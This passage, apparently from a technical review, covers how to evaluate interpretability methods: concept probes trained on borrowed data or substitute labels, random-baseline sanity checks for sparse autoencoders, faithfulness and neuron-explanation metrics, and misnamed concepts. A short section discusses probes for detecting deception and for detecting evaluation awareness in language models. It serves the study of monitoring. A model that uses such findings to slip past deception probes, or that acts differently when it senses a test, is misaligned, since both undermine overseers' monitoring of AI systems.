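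The estimated distance between datasets is more useful as a warning. Schmalwasser and colleagues used each of four kinds of Elements pictures in turn as the borrowed data and as the task. The correlation between the estimated distance and the actual difference in a probe's errors on the two datasets was above 0.9, and it was above 0.85 for Broden and the bird photographs. Ben-David and colleagues had found a similar relationship for classifiers that judge whether a product review is positive, where training on reviews of more distant products gave larger errors.

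These correlations come from few datasets. Broden and the bird dataset allow only four combinations, and in the two that pair a dataset with itself, both the distance and the difference in error should be close to zero. In addition, the positive examples came from the borrowed data and the negative ones from the task, as they would have to if a developer had no positive examples for the task. A probe can succeed on such a mixture just by telling the datasets apart, so datasets that are easy to tell apart will almost automatically produce bad probes. The correlation might be weaker with a different choice of negatives.

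The warning also ignores λ. Schmalwasser and colleagues treat λ as negligible on the assumption that the concept means the same in both datasets. Even that is doubtful for some of their pairs, such as "upperparts" in the bird data and "body" in Broden. But a shared meaning isn't enough anyway, as Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, showed with an example in which every input is a single number:

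| | Inputs | Concept present | Network's step | Activations | Concept present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed data | −1 to 0 | Above −0.5 | Adds 1 | 0 to 1 | Above 0.5 |
| Task | 1 to 2 | Below 1.5 | Subtracts 1 | 0 to 1 | Below 0.5 |

A single rule, "present between −0.5 and 1.5", correctly classifies all the inputs. The activations of the two datasets are spread evenly over the same range, so no classifier can tell them apart and the estimated distance is zero. Yet a probe that makes no mistakes on the borrowed data is wrong on every input of the task. Here λ is 1, which could be discovered only with labels for the task.

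Zhao and colleagues criticised methods that train a network to make two datasets look alike. An ordinary network is not trained this way, so a complete reversal that does not show up in the distance is unlikely, though milder versions are harder to rule out.

### When mistakes in substitute labels cancel

A developer can avoid the shift between datasets by having another model label the task's own inputs. The risk then comes from that model's labeling mistakes, and Schmalwasser and colleagues worked out which of these matter.

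Let s(x) be the substitute label for one concept, c(x) the true label and p(x) the probe's output. For a linear probe with a standard loss, training is complete when

average of (p − s) · hⱼ = 0

for every number hⱼ in the activation. If this average were positive for some hⱼ, lowering the weight on hⱼ would reduce the loss. Training on true labels would instead end with the average of (p − c) · hⱼ at zero. Now split p − c into two parts:

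p − c = (p − s) + (s − c)

In a probe trained on substitute labels, the part with p − s already averages to zero. Such a probe is therefore also the best one for the true labels exactly when

average of (s − c) · hⱼ = 0

for every j. The substitute labels can contain mistakes, as long as the mistakes don't go up or down with anything in the activations.

Schmalwasser and colleagues give the example of a labelling model that answers "boat" whenever it detects water. Suppose that, of 100 pictures, 20 show a boat on water, 20 show only water and 60 show neither. Let the network's activation h₁ be 1 for water and 0 otherwise, and let h₂ be 1 for a boat and 0 otherwise. The 20 pictures with only water are mislabelled, and all have h₁ = 1, so the average of (s − c) · h₁ is 0.2. The probe that fits these labels best is p = h₁. It matches every substitute label, but half of the pictures it flags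 contain no boat. The probe doesn't use h₂, even though h₂ identifies every boat correctly.

Suppose instead that the labelling model gets a random quarter of all labels wrong. Then, with or without water, pictures with a boat have an average label of 0.75 and pictures without one have an average of 0.25. With enough pictures, the best fit is p = 0.25 + 0.5h₂, which gives no weight to water, and a cut-off at 0.5 classifies every picture correctly.

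Strictly speaking, random flips don't satisfy the condition. A wrong label is always too low for a boat and too high for anything else, so the mistakes vary with h₂. They bring the two groups' outputs closer together but leave them on the right sides of the cut-off. One-sided mistakes can be worse. If the labelling model misses a random 60% of boats and never labels anything else as a boat, the outputs become 0.4 for boats and 0 for everything else, so no boat reaches a cut-off of 0.5. Boats still rank above everything else, so a few true labels would be enough to correct the cut-off.

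### The results on Elements

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested both problems on Elements, a set of artificial pictures that Nicolson and colleagues built with known concepts. A network trained on pictures with several shapes had to classify pictures with one shape by colour, shape and texture. With 36 classes, random guessing would be right 2.8% of the time.

The concept projections were trained on different examples or labels, and two classifiers were then attached to each. One learned to predict the class from the projection's scores. The other used the true rule that connects concepts to classes, which works only if each score measures the concept it is named after.

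| Source of the examples or labels | Accuracy on its own examples and labels | Concept accuracy on the task | Trained classifier | True rule | Similarity to the true direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task's own pictures | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.96 |
| Several shapes, all with the concept | 100% | 70% | 100% | 99% | 0.97 |
| Several shapes, at least one with the concept | 82% | 89% | 100% | 85% | 0.57 |
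| Unlike pictures, such as abstract patterns | 98% | 77% | 100% | 21% | 0.47 |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 75% | 98% | 100% | 98% | 0.02 |
| CLIP's labels | 79% | 56% | 99% | 54% | 0.05 |
| DINOv3's labels | 85% | 58% | 100% | 78% | 0.05 |
| Grounding DINO's labels | 74% | 85% | 100% | 4% | 0.02 |

The trained classifier was almost perfect in every row, as expected from the random projections. When the concepts were learned on dissimilar pictures, the true rule was right only 21% of the time, although the projection was right on 98% of pictures like those it was trained on. With labels from Grounding DINO, a model that detects objects matching a phrase, the true rule was barely better than guessing. Schmalwasser and colleagues suspect that Grounding DINO, which learned from natural images, has trouble detecting concepts in drawings of shapes on a white background.

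The row with random errors supports the theory. The probe trained on those labels agreed with them 75% of the time, as a perfect probe would, and with the true concepts 98% of the time, so it evidently ignored the errors. The probe trained on CLIP's labels agreed with them 79% of the time but with the true concepts only 56% of the time, so it must have learned many of CLIP's mistakes.

Concept accuracy is harder to interpret than it looks in the table. Each picture has three of ten possible concepts (a colour, a shape and a texture), so a projection that always answered "no" would score 70%. The projection trained on pictures in which every shape has the concept scored exactly 70%, yet the true rule worked 99% of the time. The cut-off is probably misplaced. Four striped shapes produce more activity than one, so a single striped shape falls below a cut-off that suited pictures with four. The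 direction is right, and the scores still rank the concepts correctly.

Grounding DINO's row shows the opposite. A classifier needs the colour, the shape and the texture, so one concept that the projection never detects can cause errors in every class that involves it, even when the average is 85%. Grounding DINO labelled "triangle" and "blue" perfectly, which raises the average but doesn't improve detection of the other concepts.

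In the last four rows, the similarities in the last column indicate little about accuracy, because all four are close to zero however accurate the results are. The similarity of 0.02 is therefore weak evidence against the good result with random errors, although a value that low normally means that two directions have nothing in common. According to the appendix, Schmalwasser and colleagues measured similarity to a "true" direction, which is a CAV trained on the task's pictures with true labels. For the last four rows, the other direction is a row of weights from the label-free method or a related one, which fit their weights differently.

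Two directions with a low cosine similarity can still give nearly the same answers if some numbers in the activation hardly vary. Suppose the CAV is (1, 0) and the other method finds (1, 40). Their cosine similarity is 0.025. But if h₂ always stays within 0.001 of its average, the weight of 40 changes the score by at most 0.04, and the two probes agree on almost every picture. Random label errors can produce such large weights because the loss barely discourages them. The low similarities between Ramaswamy and colleagues' CAVs may have a similar cause, so they don't prove that the vectors from ADE20k and Pascal would classify pictures differently. Running each probe on the other dataset would be a better test.

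To compare the labelling models, Schmalwasser and colleagues measured how strongly each one's mistakes correlate with the activations. On Elements, the average correlation was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, so Grounding DINO looks best by this criterion. The order is reversed when the models are compared using the true rule, with 4% for Grounding DINO, 54% for CLIP and 78% for DINOv3. This makes the correlations a poor basis for choosing between labelling models. The differences between them are also small, and an average hides which concepts the mistakes affect. The correlations do show that the mistakes are systematic, and Schmalwasser and colleagues found the same for 50 attributes of the bird photographs.

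### Probes for truth and deception

Borrowed examples cause similar failures in language models. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on statements without "not" to tell true statements from false ones. From the fourth layer on, the probes were almost perfect on such statements. But on the negated versions, their AUC in layers 4 to 10 was close to 0, meaning they scored nearly every false statement above the true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked well on both. The failure in the earlier layers resembles Zhao and colleagues' reversal, except that a classifier could presumably detect the negation, so the distance between the datasets would give a warning.

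In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), each probe had an AUC above 0.95 on the kind of truthfulness it was trained on. But a probe trained on one unusual kind of lying had an AUC of only about 0.28 on several other kinds, well below chance. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one of them. This means that λ, the combined error of the best single probe, was small, and that the poor transfer came from the narrow training data.

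It may be possible to correct for this without retraining on the new data. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* restricted deception probes for Llama 3.1 8B to a few of the main directions along which the training activations vary. With the right directions, the probes did almost as well on three unfamiliar datasets as probes trained on those datasets. A language model could help choose the directions by reading the examples that activate each one most and least. Without labels from the new data, however, the right directions are hard to choose, and a mistaken choice would again go unnoticed.

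### The true labels that remain necessary

Computing s − c requires c, so the condition on substitute labels can be checked only with true labels for the task. Schmalwasser and colleagues had these because they used Elements and annotated bird data. Estimating λ also requires true labels for the task, and Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough labelled task data to do so wouldn't have needed to borrow data.

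Testing a probe takes fewer labels than training one, and a few hundred from the task are enough for a rough estimate of its concept accuracy. Checking the labelling model's mistakes takes more labels. Detecting a correlation of 0.14 between the mistakes and any one of 512 numbers takes about 750, after correcting for the 512 tests. It makes sense to measure the probe's accuracy first and look at correlations only if the accuracy is low.

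A few labelled examples can be enough if they come from the task. A test on borrowed examples can't replace them, as shown by the probe that scored 98% on pictures unlike the task's. Another model can supply labels for training a mapping with little effort, but the mapping then needs a test that doesn't depend on that model.

The two sources also combine well. Ben-David and colleagues train a classifier to minimise

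α × (error on task labels) + (1 − α) × (error on borrowed labels)

and derive the best α from the number of labels and the distance between the datasets. In their example with product reviews and 1,600 word counts, borrowed labels stop being useful once there are about 3,130 labels for the task. Beyond that point, even an unlimited supply of borrowed labels would do more harm than good. For a layer of 512 numbers and the same distance, their formula gives about 1,000. These thresholds come from a loose bound and are only a rough guide, but they suggest that a developer with a few dozen task labels should keep the borrowed ones.

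No such mixture is possible for a concept that nobody can observe. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to distinguish tests from real use, and the probes also worked on real-world prompts of both kinds. But as in the study by Heidari and colleagues, the labels for both the training and the real-world prompts recorded where a prompt came from, not what the model believed.

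## Whether a meaningless mapping can pass the tests

When true labels are missing, researchers rely on scores that don't require them, such as how well a description predicts a feature's activity or how much of an activation can be reconstructed from a list of concepts. A score such as 0.87 means little until we know what a meaningless mapping would score. Researchers can find out by running the same test on a random mapping as a baseline.

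Suppose meaningful mappings pass a test 95% of the time and meaningless ones 5% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that a mapping is meaningful by 19. If meaningless mappings pass 90% of the time, a pass raises the odds by only about 6%, which makes it very weak evidence. Even a test that random mappings fail may pass a mapping that tracks a related but wrong concept. For example, a direction that responds to grass would beat a random direction at finding pictures with stripes if most of the striped things in the pictures were zebras on grass.

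In post-hoc bottleneck models, random concept projections gave almost as high class accuracy as real ones, so high class accuracy doesn't show that a mapping is meaningful. Matching a network to an algorithm has the same problem if the alignment map is unrestricted. The most detailed checks of this kind have been done on sparse autoencoders.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues began with artificial activations whose features they knew. Each activation had 100 numbers and was a sum of about 20 of 3,200 random directions. They trained autoencoders of four designs on these activations, each with the correct number of features and the correct number active at a time.

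When all directions were equally common, one design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. The other three explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. For example, only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK feature. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its stricter limit on how many features may be active on each input, which leaves less room for alternatives. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them the most common ones.

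Wrong directions can rebuild much of an activation because, among enough random directions, some will partly align with it. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest one typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with a given activation, so it accounts for 0.35², or 12%, of the activation's squared length. Subtracting that part and repeating the search on the remainder, for 20 steps in all, leaves roughly 0.88²⁰, or 8%, so a careful search can rebuild about nine tenths of the activation. An autoencoder would do worse with the same list because it chooses its features in a single step.

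The artificial features were independent of each other, unlike real ones. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used a larger artificial test with correlated features and broad features that contain narrower ones. TopK again did best. With 100 active features, it explained 95% of the variance, and its features had an average similarity of 0.83 to the true ones. One of the other designs, with 20 active features, explained 77% of the variance and had an average similarity of 0.31.

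Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders and three baselines on real activations from two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3 8B. An autoencoder's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder contains the directions used to rebuild the activation.

- In the frozen decoder, the directions keep their random starting values and only the encoder learns.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.
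- In the frozen encoder, the weights that detect each feature stay random, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.

They compared these with fully trained autoencoders on several standard tests. The probing test picks the single feature that best separates texts with a concept from texts without it, and measures how accurately that feature classifies new texts (guessing gives 0.50). The causal editing test replaces features of "Paris", for example, with those of "Tokyo". The model should now place the city in Japan but still answer that its people speak French. The score is the average of success at changing one fact and success at leaving the others alone. These are the results for BatchTopK on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B:

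| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's main comparison uses the best baseline for each test. These baselines scored 0.87 against the fully trained autoencoders' 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. No single baseline came close on all three tests. Across both models, the fully trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, and say explicitly that the results are not a verdict against the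 autoencoders themselves.

The baselines are also less meaningless than their names suggest. The interpretability score depends on when a feature is active, which is determined by the encoder, and the encoder is trained freely in both decoder baselines. A soft-frozen direction can be 0.8 times its random starting direction plus 0.6 times a learned one, which gives it a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the learned direction. For two random directions in this layer, the similarity is typically about 0.02. Only the frozen encoder makes a feature's activity largely random, and only about 30% of its features had an interpretability score above 0.7. So the interpretability result doesn't show that random activity is as easy to describe as learned activity.

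The causal editing test has a different problem. An edit that does nothing should score about 0.5, because it fails to change the target fact but leaves the others alone. One frozen autoencoder for Llama 3 8B failed completely, explaining none of the variance and reaching a probing accuracy of exactly 0.50. It still scored 0.485 for causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version, so on that layer the test can hardly distinguish a working autoencoder from a broken one. The frozen decoder's 0.55 in the table is also close to the score for doing nothing, so it is poor evidence that random directions are good for editing.

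Defenders can also argue that many autoencoders stop training too early. Korznikov and colleagues found that after 5% of training, one autoencoder already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, though most of its directions had hardly moved. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, followed much longer training on a small network that does modular arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving after 20 passes through the data. The directions from separate training runs at first resembled each other no more than random ones would, but the resemblance kept growing for over 1,000 passes and reached 2.44 times the random level. Longer training can therefore produce directions that are clearly better than random, but reconstruction can't be used to tell when that has happened. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* proposes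 always reporting such similarities next to the value for random directions.

### Features of an untrained network

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead and trained ordinary sparse autoencoders on its activations. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. Another was randomised the same way but kept the original embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the start of the network. A third was the model before training. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector every time a token occurred, so that no token had a consistent representation.

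For each autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 randomly chosen features and then judged whether marked tokens fitted the descriptions. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably worse than the trained one.

Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers preserve structure that is already in the text. If an activation is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz with most of the numbers in z equal to zero, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

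Wx = (WD)z

A random layer changes the directions but not z, which records which of them are active. If each token starts with its own vector, it still has its own vector after the layer, and an autoencoder can learn a feature for that token. In further experiments, random layers seemed to make some inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

They also used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity is spread over different tokens. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In the random models, it was usually lower and did not rise from layer to layer. This separates the trained models from the random ones, but the control had high entropy in every layer because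 its features responded to no token in particular. A meaningless mapping can therefore also pass a test that only requires high entropy.

An early version of the paper led to a forum discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, in which several people defended sparse autoencoders. One wrote that the similar scores probably come from single-token features, which are the easiest to describe and predict. Another blamed the evaluation methods and offered to bet that features of random networks are much worse. Commenters also pointed out that Anthropic had run a similar check on a one-layer model in 2023. With random weights, many features responded to single tokens. The others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of contexts such as computer code and had no sensible interpretation.

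The defenders' explanation seems right, and Heap and colleagues accept much of it. They don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. If a feature of a random network responds to the word "span", then "responds to the word 'span'" is a correct description and deserves a high score. So the result isn't evidence that descriptions are inaccurate. It does show that we can't use an average description score to judge whether a network learned anything interesting, though people had often used it that way.

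### A perfect explanation as a second check

A perfect mapping should score better than a random one on a good test. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja used both kinds of mapping to compare measures of output faithfulness for image classifiers.

They first argue against tests that delete concepts in order of importance and record how much the output changes, as in ACE and CRAFT, because it's unclear what deleting a concept means. Setting its value to zero may not remove it cleanly. In the zebra example, the cow and lion had no stripes, but their value along the direction for stripes was 2.4. Photograph B, with activation (7, 4), has a zebra score of 20. Reducing its stripes value to 2.4 gives the activation (2.52, 0.64) and a score of 9.9. Reducing it to zero gives (0.6, −0.8) and a score of 2.1. Deleting stripes therefore appears to lower the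 score by either 10.1 or 17.9, depending on which value counts as deletion.

The second problem is that a network can behave unpredictably on activations unlike any it normally produces. For instance, many layers end with a ReLU, so they can never produce the −0.8 in this example. Filling holes in a picture with realistic content reduces the problem, but it requires a good model of what realistic pictures look like.

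Kumar and Ahuja prefer to compute the output from the explanation and compare it with the network's real output. They want this calculation to be simple enough for a person to follow, to use every part of the explanation, and to be tested on all classes. Their measure, SURF, multiplies the amount of each concept by its importance and adds up the results:

estimated score for class i = Σₖ αᵢₖ pᵢₖ(h)

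Here pᵢₖ(h) is the amount of concept k in the activation, and αᵢₖ is its importance for class i. The final layer of a classifier has the same form, apart from an added constant. If its weights for "zebra" are (4, 3), the score for the activation (6, 2) is 4 × 6 + 3 × 2 = 30. We can also describe this score using a single concept with the direction (0.8, 0.6), an amount of 6 and an importance of 5, which gives 6 × 5 = 30.

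SURF reports the average error in the class scores and the error in the probabilities. The probability error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the real and estimated probabilities. For example, if the real probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the estimated ones are (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the error is 0.2.

For their check, Kumar and Ahuja took a classifier for 101 kinds of object and used its own final-layer weights as a perfect explanation. Then they randomised the importances, and finally the concepts as well. They compared SURF with the completeness measure of Yeh and colleagues and the reconstruction measure that Zhang and colleagues used for ICE. The percentages show how often each measure's calculation arrived at the same top class as the network:

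| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random importances and concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| Reconstruction | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| SURF | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |

Completeness was far higher for the random explanation than for the perfect one. The small network that turns concept scores back into activations seems to have trained badly on the perfect explanation. The class weights contain everything needed to compute the class scores, so an ideal network would have reached 100% completeness. With a different training loss, completeness was about 6% in all three cases. Completeness may therefore be sound in principle, but the score computed in practice can be badly wrong.

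Reconstruction failed only because it ignores the importances. SURF passed, but the check favours it because the perfect explanation has exactly the form SURF assumes. The 97.5% shows that agreement on the top class is a weak criterion. With random importances, SURF's error in the probabilities was 0.862, almost as bad as the 0.883 for a completely random explanation.

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven methods on the same classifier, with five concepts per class. Besides methods described earlier, they tested CDISCO, which finds concept directions by singular value decomposition; MCD, which represents each concept with several directions; and HU-MCD, a version of MCD that first divides pictures into objects.

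| Method | Same top class | Error in probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 |
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 |
| Random explanation | 1.3% | 0.883 |

CRAFT estimated probabilities about as badly as a random explanation, although it got the top class right 90.6% of the time. This can happen if the estimated class scores are in roughly the right order but much too close together, so that every class gets nearly the same probability. The scale of CRAFT's importances may be the cause, because they are Sobol indices, which measure shares of variance and weren't designed as weights for adding up concepts. Multiplying them all by a constant might remove much of the error. The benchmark shows that people can't simply add up CRAFT's concepts to get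 the network's output, but it doesn't show that the concepts are as bad as random ones.

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful. One reason they give is that most of the methods learn a class's concepts only from pictures of that class, but then have to estimate the class's score on pictures of everything else. The sparse autoencoder learns from all the pictures together, and it did best at estimating people's ages, with an average error of 3.7 years compared with 32.6 for CDISCO. On a task with many facial attributes, MCD did best, and only MCD, ICE and the sparse autoencoder did much better than chance.

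SURF works only for a network's final layer, where a weighted sum of concepts reasonably approximates what the network does. After an earlier layer, the network still applies nonlinear steps, which a weighted sum generally cannot reproduce. Kumar and Ahuja leave an extension to earlier layers for future work.

### Descriptions that are half right

A measure that rejects complete nonsense may still accept a description that is much too broad or too narrow. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, looked for this weakness in 18 measures of how well a description fits a neuron. In their example, a neuron that responds to pets is active on the first three of six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. They define recall as the share of activating pictures that show the concept, and precision as the share of pictures with the concept that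 activate the neuron. IoU (intersection over union) is the number of pictures that both show the concept and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one.

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall gives "pet" and "animal" the same score, and precision gives "pet", "dog" and "cat" the same score. Only IoU scores "pet" higher than every other concept.

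Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests that start from correct labels. The missing-labels test removes a random half of the positive labels, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra-labels test doubles the number of positive labels by adding random ones, which imitates a description that is too broad. A good measure should give a lower score in both cases. To pass, its score had to fall by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons, both in real networks and in simulations.

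Most failures involve rare concepts. Suppose a neuron is active on exactly the 10 pictures, out of 20,000, that show a concept:

| Measure | Correct labels | Half missing | Twice as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.99975 | 0.9995 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Accuracy hardly changes, as is usual when a concept is rare. Five measures passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Accuracy failed both tests. The AUC failed one of them, and which one depended on whether the neuron's activity or the concept was being predicted.

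Correlation also failed the extra-labels test when half the inputs were those that activated the neuron most and the other half were random. Researchers often sample this way, as Bills and colleagues did for GPT-4's descriptions of neurons. In the example with 20,000 pictures, a random sample of 25 would include at least one of the 10 wrongly labelled pictures only about 1% of the time, so the mistake would almost always go unnoticed.

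The interpretability scores in the work on random baselines have a similar weakness. Suppose a feature is active on 0.2% of passages, all about animals, and 2% of all passages are about animals. A language model uses the description "animals" to guess which passages activate the feature, given 50 that do and 50 random others. It gets all of the first 50 right and about 49 of the others, because only one of them is likely to be about animals. The description scores 99%, although 90% of the passages about animals don't activate the feature. Features of a partly random autoencoder could score well for the same reason.

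Tests on generated pictures, such as the activation rate of Ji and colleagues, tend to err in the other direction because they measure precision. Oikarinen and colleagues note that generated examples can't include every kind of input that shows a concept, and advise against relying on them alone.

Oikarinen and colleagues also tried the measures on units whose correct descriptions they knew, such as the output neurons of classifiers, and checked whether correct descriptions scored higher than incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0, correlation scored 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87 and recall 0.67. Another drawback of cosine similarity is that it depends heavily on a neuron's average activity. Correlation is probably the best default, as long as the inputs are a random sample or the calculation corrects for how they were chosen. However, they treat passing the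 two tests as necessary but not sufficient.

### Reliability and validity

Psychologists have long measured things they can't observe directly, such as intelligence, and have developed ways to evaluate their tests. A test is reliable if repeating it gives about the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024) applies psychologists' methods for evaluating tests to measures of concepts in language models.

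They measured 200 concepts from a small Pythia model, half of them neurons and half sparse autoencoder features. To check reliability, they repeated each measure on the same data and also compared its results on ten batches of text. For the batches they used Cronbach's alpha. With J batches, it is

α = J/(J − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances within batches / variance of the total score)

where each variance is taken over the concepts. If all batches have the same variance and the correlation between any two of them is r, this becomes Jr / (1 + (J − 1)r). With ten batches, a correlation of only 0.47 is enough to reach 0.9, the usual minimum. A measure can therefore be reliable on ten batches of text but quite noisy on one.

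Four measures fell below 0.9 on at least one of the two checks. One was the score from a language model that describes a concept and then predicts its activity. Two others counted how often the words that most activate a concept occur together, and the fourth measured how a tiny change to the activation affects the model's training loss. The language model's score seems to have been noisy rather than irrelevant, because it still had a correlation of 0.54 with people's ratings of how understandable the concepts' inputs were. The best automatic alternative, which measures how similar the activating words are in meaning, reached 0.56 with much less computation.

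Li and colleagues checked validity by comparing measures of the same property with measures of different properties. Two measures of faithfulness, or how strongly a concept affects the output, should agree more with each other than with a measure of how understandable the concept is. This was true on average, but some faithfulness measures were evidently only weakly related. The change in training loss when a concept is removed had a correlation of only 0.13 to 0.15 with two gradient-based faithfulness measures, but 0.27 with the similarity of the activating words, which is a measure of understandability.

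Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran a similar check on SAEBench, the most widely used set of tests for sparse autoencoders. Chanin repeated the tests on the same autoencoder with different random seeds to find how large a difference between two single runs must be to be meaningful. For probing with one feature, the minimum meaningful difference was 0.035. Korznikov and colleagues found a smaller gap of 0.03 between their trained and partly random autoencoders, but they averaged over three runs, which makes smaller gaps meaningful. For average interpretability scores, the minimum was 0.016. This is compatible with the low reliability that Li and colleagues found, because the noise in the scores of single concepts largely cancels out in an average.

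Chanin also included a perfect autoencoder, made from the true features of SynthSAEBench. One test trains a probe on biased examples, such as a set in which all the doctors are men, then deletes the features most closely linked to the bias and measures how much of the bias disappears. On this test, 11 of 35 trained autoencoders scored better than the perfect one. Another test deletes the features that matter most to one probe and checks whether other probes still work. Its scores often fell as autoencoders trained for longer. Both tests delete features by setting them to zero, so their failure fits Kumar and Ahuja's objection to deletion.

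Probing did better, with scores that mostly rose with the true quality of the features. But with 16 features per probe, nearly every trained autoencoder was more than 99% accurate at detecting single true features that it had room to learn, even though the average similarity between learned and true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin recommends a newer version of the probing test that uses 113 datasets instead of 5, but even that version did not reliably separate variants of the same design.

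## Whether passing the tests shows that the concept's name is right

A mapping that beats every random baseline can still have the wrong name. To check the name, researchers have to compare it with other meaningful names that fit the same data.

### Basketball or orange

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) gives the example of a dataset in which basketballs are the only orange objects. A CAV trained to find basketballs in that dataset may stand for "orange" instead.

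Suppose a layer computes two numbers. The first, h₁, is 1 if the picture shows something orange and 0 otherwise. The second, h₂, is 1 if it shows something with the shape and seams of a basketball and 0 otherwise. If all the basketballs in the dataset are orange and nothing else in it is, every picture has the activation (1, 1) or (0, 0). Because the two numbers are always equal, a typical linear probe weights them equally and finds the direction (0.71, 0.71). The probe correctly classifies every held-out picture from the same source.

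Now suppose the network's score for "basketball game" is 4h₁, which depends only on the colour. A small step along the probe's direction raises the score in every picture, so the TCAV score is 1. If we replace the activation of a picture without a basketball with that of a picture with one, the score rises from 0 to 4, as we would expect if the network recognised basketballs. The probe can therefore predict which pictures contain basketballs, and its direction can affect the output, even though the network is responding to orange.

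New pictures can separate the two concepts:

| New picture | Activation | Score if the network uses colour | Score if it uses shape | Score if it needs both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange traffic cone | (1, 0) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue basketball | (0, 1) | 0 | 4 | 0 |

This network gives the cone a score of 4, so the cone alone is enough to reject "basketball". If the cone had scored 0, telling "basketball" from "orange basketball" would have required the blue basketball.

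Random pictures rarely separate concepts that nearly always occur together, so someone has to think of colour as a rival explanation and find a picture of a cone to test it. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, recommend testing every finding against such explicit alternatives. They compare the problem to reverse inference in neuroscience, where researchers infer a particular mental process from activity in a brain region, although the same region may take part in many processes.

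### Finding an activation and explaining it

Natural language autoencoders describe an activation in whole sentences, which creates more chances to misname the concept. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can be good enough to rebuild an activation without correctly describing what the activation does.

Their example is a description that links the activation to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. Those two words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right region of activation space. In that case, deleting the claim about softening bad news would leave the score unchanged. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new words moved the reconstruction.

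A false description can score better than a true one. Suppose the real activation is (6, 2), and the reconstructor produces (5.5, 2.4) from the true description and (5.6, 2.1) from the false one. The squared errors are 0.41 and 0.17, so training would favour the false description.

One objection is based on an experiment in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed Claude's rhymes by editing "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edited word pointed to a different region of activation space. They add that the evidence about what the activation does came from the model's new rhymes, which the reconstruction score doesn't include.

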